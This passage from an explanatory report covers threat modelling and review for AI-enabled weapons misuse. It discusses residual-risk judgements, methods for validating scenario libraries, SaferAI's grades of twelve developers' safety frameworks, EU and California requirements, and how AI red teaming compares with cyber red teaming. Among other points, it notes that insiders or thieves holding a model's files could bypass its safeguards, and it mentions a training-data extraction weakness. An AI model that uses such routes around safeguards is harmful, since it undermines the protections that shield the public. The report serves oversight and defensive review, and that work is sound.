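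The estimate applies only to the actors in the scenario. As *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3. An employee who could copy the model's files, or a state that stole them, might bypass all the safeguards on the public chatbot. Classifiers designed to stop novices may not stop experts. A residual risk report should therefore give a separate judgement for each type of actor. Otherwise, an executive may take "the safeguards work" to cover people nobody tested them against.

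When the team records its release decision, it should include what would overturn the estimate. For Scenario 12, the team might commit to reassessing the model if someone finds a universal jailbreak, if the company starts offering access through resellers, or if monitoring takes longer than two weeks to detect misuse. A company that has released the model's files for download cannot tighten access later, so it has to assume from the start, when making its estimate, that some users will remove the safeguards.

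## Judging whether the threat modelling is good enough

Successful attacks with unconventional weapons are so rare that analysts can seldom check a threat model against events. Suppose one team puts the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% and another at 1%, the two central figures in Righetti's report on lone actors. The first estimate implies a 98.5% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and the second implies a 90% chance. If ten years did pass without one, someone who had thought the two teams equally likely to be right would now favour the first by only 52% to 48%. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour the first team by twenty to one.

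Safeguards make threat models even harder to judge, because a threat model that leads a company to block an attack then looks like a false alarm. Reviewers therefore have to check the parts they can observe and accept that the overall probability will stay uncertain.

### Partial checks against the world

One check is to compare the work of independent teams. Teams that list routes separately to avoid path fixation can also estimate how many routes they have both missed, using a formula that ecologists use to count animals:

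estimated number of routes = (routes team 1 found × routes team 2 found) ÷ routes both teams found

Suppose one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 15 routes. The teams have found 14 between them, so they have probably missed about one. If only 4 routes appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have then found 18 and probably missed about twelve.

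The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. If the teams have similar training, the list will look more complete than it is. Agreement between studies can mislead in the same way. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks, and three of them involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two competent teams' estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one is badly wrong. A company should not base a release on either estimate until it knows why they differ.

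Historical cases offer a second check if the team did not use them to build the model. At the start, someone outside the team should set aside a few obscure plots and remove identifying details, because experts will recognise famous ones. Once the library is finished, the team receives a description of each actor and predicts where the attempt failed. Poor predictions show that the model's stages or descriptions of actors are unrealistic, but good predictions are weaker evidence because there are so few cases. If the team names the right stage in four cases out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. This check also cannot test the team's assumptions about AI, because the attackers in these cases did not have it.

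Recorded forecasts test the team's judgement about AI more directly. A team can forecast results it will soon see, such as whether the next model will pass the cheese test from Scenario 12, whereas nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe within a useful time. One way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gives 50% scores 0.25. After twenty or thirty forecasts, a reviewer can begin to see whether the team regularly overestimates or underestimates new models. The large laboratory trial of novices in 2025 gave every team a chance to record a prediction before the results came out. But a team that predicts test scores well may still be wrong about how a test relates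 to an attack.

A single observed case of misuse, such as those Anthropic published in September 2026, can prove that a scenario library has a gap by refuting the assumption that nobody would use a model in that way. The absence of observed cases is much weaker evidence that the library has no gaps, because monitoring can miss attempts. If a company's monitoring catches a third of serious attempts and three groups have tried, there is about a 30% chance that it has caught none of them.

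### Checking the argument

A threat model can also contain errors of reasoning, which a reviewer can find without waiting for events. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to lay out the reasoning for inspection. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template starts with the claim that there is no unacceptable risk, then moves to particular scenarios, proxy tasks and finally test results. It covers cyberattacks, but the structure would suit weapons scenarios too.

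Each of these moves needs its own supporting claim. A team that replaces "no unacceptable risk" with a list of scenarios must also argue that the list is complete. If it replaces a real skill with a proxy task, it must argue that the task represents the skill. Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail. In Scenario 12, one claim would be that people who can diagnose a failed cheese could also diagnose a failure at stage D. A defeater would be that the faults at stage D are much less well documented.

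In their template, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest scenarios first, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where skills often build on one another. In biology, however, an agent might give poor advice on lab work and still run software that most scientists cannot use. A team assessing weapons risks would have to show that the hard scenarios depend on the easy ones before taking this shortcut.

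Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so under the template the developer instead provides evidence that it monitors for them, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can respond effectively.

### The 2025 grades

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision.

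What they call risk modelling is close to threat modelling. It makes up 40% of the mark for risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so it decides only a tenth of a company's overall grade. It has three parts:

- **Published models (40%):** the company publishes a risk model for every type of risk it covers, with dangerous details removed
- **Method (40%):** the company explains how it builds the models
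- **Outside validation (20%):** independent experts review the models and answer for their opinions

The mark for method has its own weights. A precisely defined process, such as one that uses event trees or fault trees, earns up to 70%. A way of feeding red-team findings back into the models earns up to 15%, and putting the most severe and probable risks first earns the remaining 15%. Meta scored 50%, 0% and 25% on these, so its mark for method was

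(0.7 × 50%) + (0.15 × 0%) + (0.15 × 25%) ≈ 39%

and its mark for risk modelling as a whole was

(0.4 × 50%) + (0.4 × 39%) + (0.2 × 25%) ≈ 41%

| Company | Published models | Method | Outside validation | Risk modelling | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% | 21% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% | 33% |
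| G42 | 10% | 2% | 50% | 15% | 24% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 9% | 0% | 14% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Amazon | 10% | 4% | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| Cohere | 10% | 11% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

A company's overall grade is not a reliable guide to its threat modelling. OpenAI came second overall but fourth for risk modelling. xAI came second for risk modelling because it published the steps in a weapons scenario, but it had the lowest score for treating the risks it described. The most neglected item was feeding red-team findings back into risk models. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and Nvidia scored 10%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 49% for risk modelling.

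The grades measure published commitments, and a company's internal work may be better or worse. OpenAI scored 9% for method, although it advertised for a full-time threat modeller and requires an advisory group to approve its threat models. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its evaluation results. They checked whether a framework describes a process but did not assess the quality of that process. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's grade warrants some caution.

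Several of these grades are for documents that have since been replaced. Meta's score is for its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*, and Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026 and has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review, which could raise the company's marks for validation. But it also weakened a commitment in earlier versions to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

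Newer grades cover much more than threat modelling. In December 2025, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, listed "transparent threat modeling" among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

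The institute advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably. Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different things. A company can state exactly what trial result would make it act, as Amazon's researchers did, without claiming to know the precise annual chance of an attack.

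### What the EU and California require

Published frameworks now have legal consequences. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and base their risk modelling on those scenarios. They must also set thresholds for each risk by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) presents this requirement alongside the companies' own policies. A company therefore has to describe a danger before its model poses it, which it can hardly do without a scenario about a more capable model.

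California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. This requirement leaves the quality of the scenarios behind the thresholds largely to the developer. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines could discourage the detail that a reviewer needs.

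METR's comparison also helps reviewers see which threats a company has left out. In December 2025, six of the twelve policies covered all four types of CBRN weapon. OpenAI's and Meta's covered chemical and biological weapons, and Magic's and G42's covered only biological ones. A narrow policy may be justified, as OpenAI's explanation about classified nuclear knowledge shows, but the company should give its reasons.

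Google DeepMind's policy links scenarios to thresholds especially clearly. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm by those paths. Its CBRN threshold refers to uplift in "reference scenarios", so a reviewer should ask to see those scenarios. For developers starting from nothing, METR (2025) has published an example framework, drawn mainly from the Code, that moves from identifying risks to analysing them and deciding which to accept.

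### Are the threat models too vague?

Peppin and colleagues argue that claims about AI and biological risk rest on poorly specified threat models. They examined one in which a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack, and another in which specialised biological software helps someone design something harmful. They found no empirical study that connected better access to information with the later stages of an attack, where an actor needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The studies they did find had serious gaps. One had no comparison group without a language model, and Anthropic's report of "minor uplift" from Claude 3 did not give the number of participants. They recommend analysing the whole chain from intention to harm.

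Defenders of the developers' approach can reply that nobody can safely test the whole chain, so demanding complete proof would mean waiting for an attack. They can also point to progress since 2024. Researchers have run a large laboratory trial, Righetti has estimated every stage from intention to deaths for one type of actor, and Amazon's researchers have published exact criteria for participants and results.

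The criticism of method still applies to any developer that cannot produce the scenario behind its threshold. Peppin and colleagues' finding of no immediate risk is outdated because it concerned the models of 2024. It was also weaker than it looked at the time, because if the studies were too small and poorly specified to show that models were dangerous, they could not show that models were safe either. They partly anticipated this and wrote that it would be irresponsible to read their paper as a dismissal of the risk.

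### Should AI red teams work like cyber red teams?

Sinha and colleagues complain instead that AI red teaming lacks the established procedures of cyber red teaming. A cyber team's rules of engagement specify the scope, the attacker to imitate, the legal protections, and who will tell whom about any weakness. Without such arrangements, a finding may not reach everyone who needs it. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

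Some experts object that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that rules borrowed from software would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it lies in the AI or in the software around it. They add that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

Their answer is convincing for attacks on an AI system but applies less well to weapons misuse, where the target is outside the computer. A cyber red team can try to break in and see whether it succeeds, but a weapons red team can only carry out the harmless parts of a plan. Cyber teams also expect to publish a weakness after a grace period, which would be reckless if it revealed a lasting gap in society's defences. Written rules of engagement are easy to apply to weapons red teams too, so a company has little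 excuse for not having them.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with a week can learn a good deal by asking ten questions. A team that works well should already have the evidence to answer them, so a long delay in producing it suggests a problem with the team's work.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor? | A profile with skills, budget, deadline and aims | "Well-resourced", with no limits |
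| What is the baseline? | A dated list of the tools the actor has without the model | A baseline that shifts with each release |
| Did the team fix its assumptions before testing? | Signed and dated scenarios, with every earlier version | An estimate that fell just before a launch, without new evidence |
| What has the team left out? | The features in its grid and the reasons for each exclusion | Exclusions without reasons, or one type of actor in most scenarios |
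| Did anyone look for other routes? | Lists that separate teams wrote before they met | Five experts who all commented on the same draft |
| Does each test match a stage? | A table that links tests to stages, and an argument for each proxy task | A benchmark that nobody can connect to a scenario |
| Does the team learn from red teaming and misuse? | One finding, traced to the scenario it changed | Findings that stay with the testers |
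| Does the library keep up? | The log of changes after the last major advance | A library unchanged after a major new capability, such as agents that run biological software |
| How good are the team's forecasts? | Predictions with dates, results and scores | Predictions that the team wrote down afterwards |
| What happens at the threshold? | A decision rule and the name of whoever applies it | "Appropriate measures" |

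Even a good team will fail on some lines. A new team may have no forecasts to show, and a small developer may have only one group available to list routes. But if a developer fails on the actor, the timing of its assumptions or the match between tests and stages, its test results cannot support a release decision, however well it does on the rest.

### Working from redacted material

Most reviewers will see letters in place of the stage names, but they can still check the arithmetic. If a record gives five stages chances of 90%, 90%, 80%, 30% and 50%, and then a total of 20%, the total is too high, because the product is only about 10%. The team may have allowed for repeated attempts at one stage, in which case the record should give the number of attempts. Each letter must refer to the same stage in every document, so that reviewers can match a test of D in one document to D in another.

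Reviewers can also check that a company hasn't changed its assumptions since before testing began, without opening the restricted file that contains them. Before testing, the company computes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, and gives it to the reviewer. A specialist with access to the file can later recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matches.

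Some questions can't be answered without the hidden text, such as whether a proxy task is as hard as the stage it represents. For these, the reviewer can choose scenarios at random and have a vetted specialist answer fixed questions about them. If four of a library's sixteen scenarios have a serious flaw, a random sample of four has a 73% chance of including at least one, and a sample of six has an 88% chance. The company should not choose the sample, because it would probably offer its best work.

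The company should give a reason for each redaction, such as public safety, trade secrets or a legal duty. A reviewer can accept that a laboratory detail is too dangerous to share and still ask why the company has removed the number of participants in a trial. If the missing material could change the conclusion, the reviewer should report "unable to judge" and state which question remains open.

The reviewer should also settle the right to publish their findings before seeing any of the company's material. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded included a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Written rules of engagement can supply this commitment. They should let the company remove dangerous details from the reviewer's report, but not change its conclusion or delay it until after the model's release.
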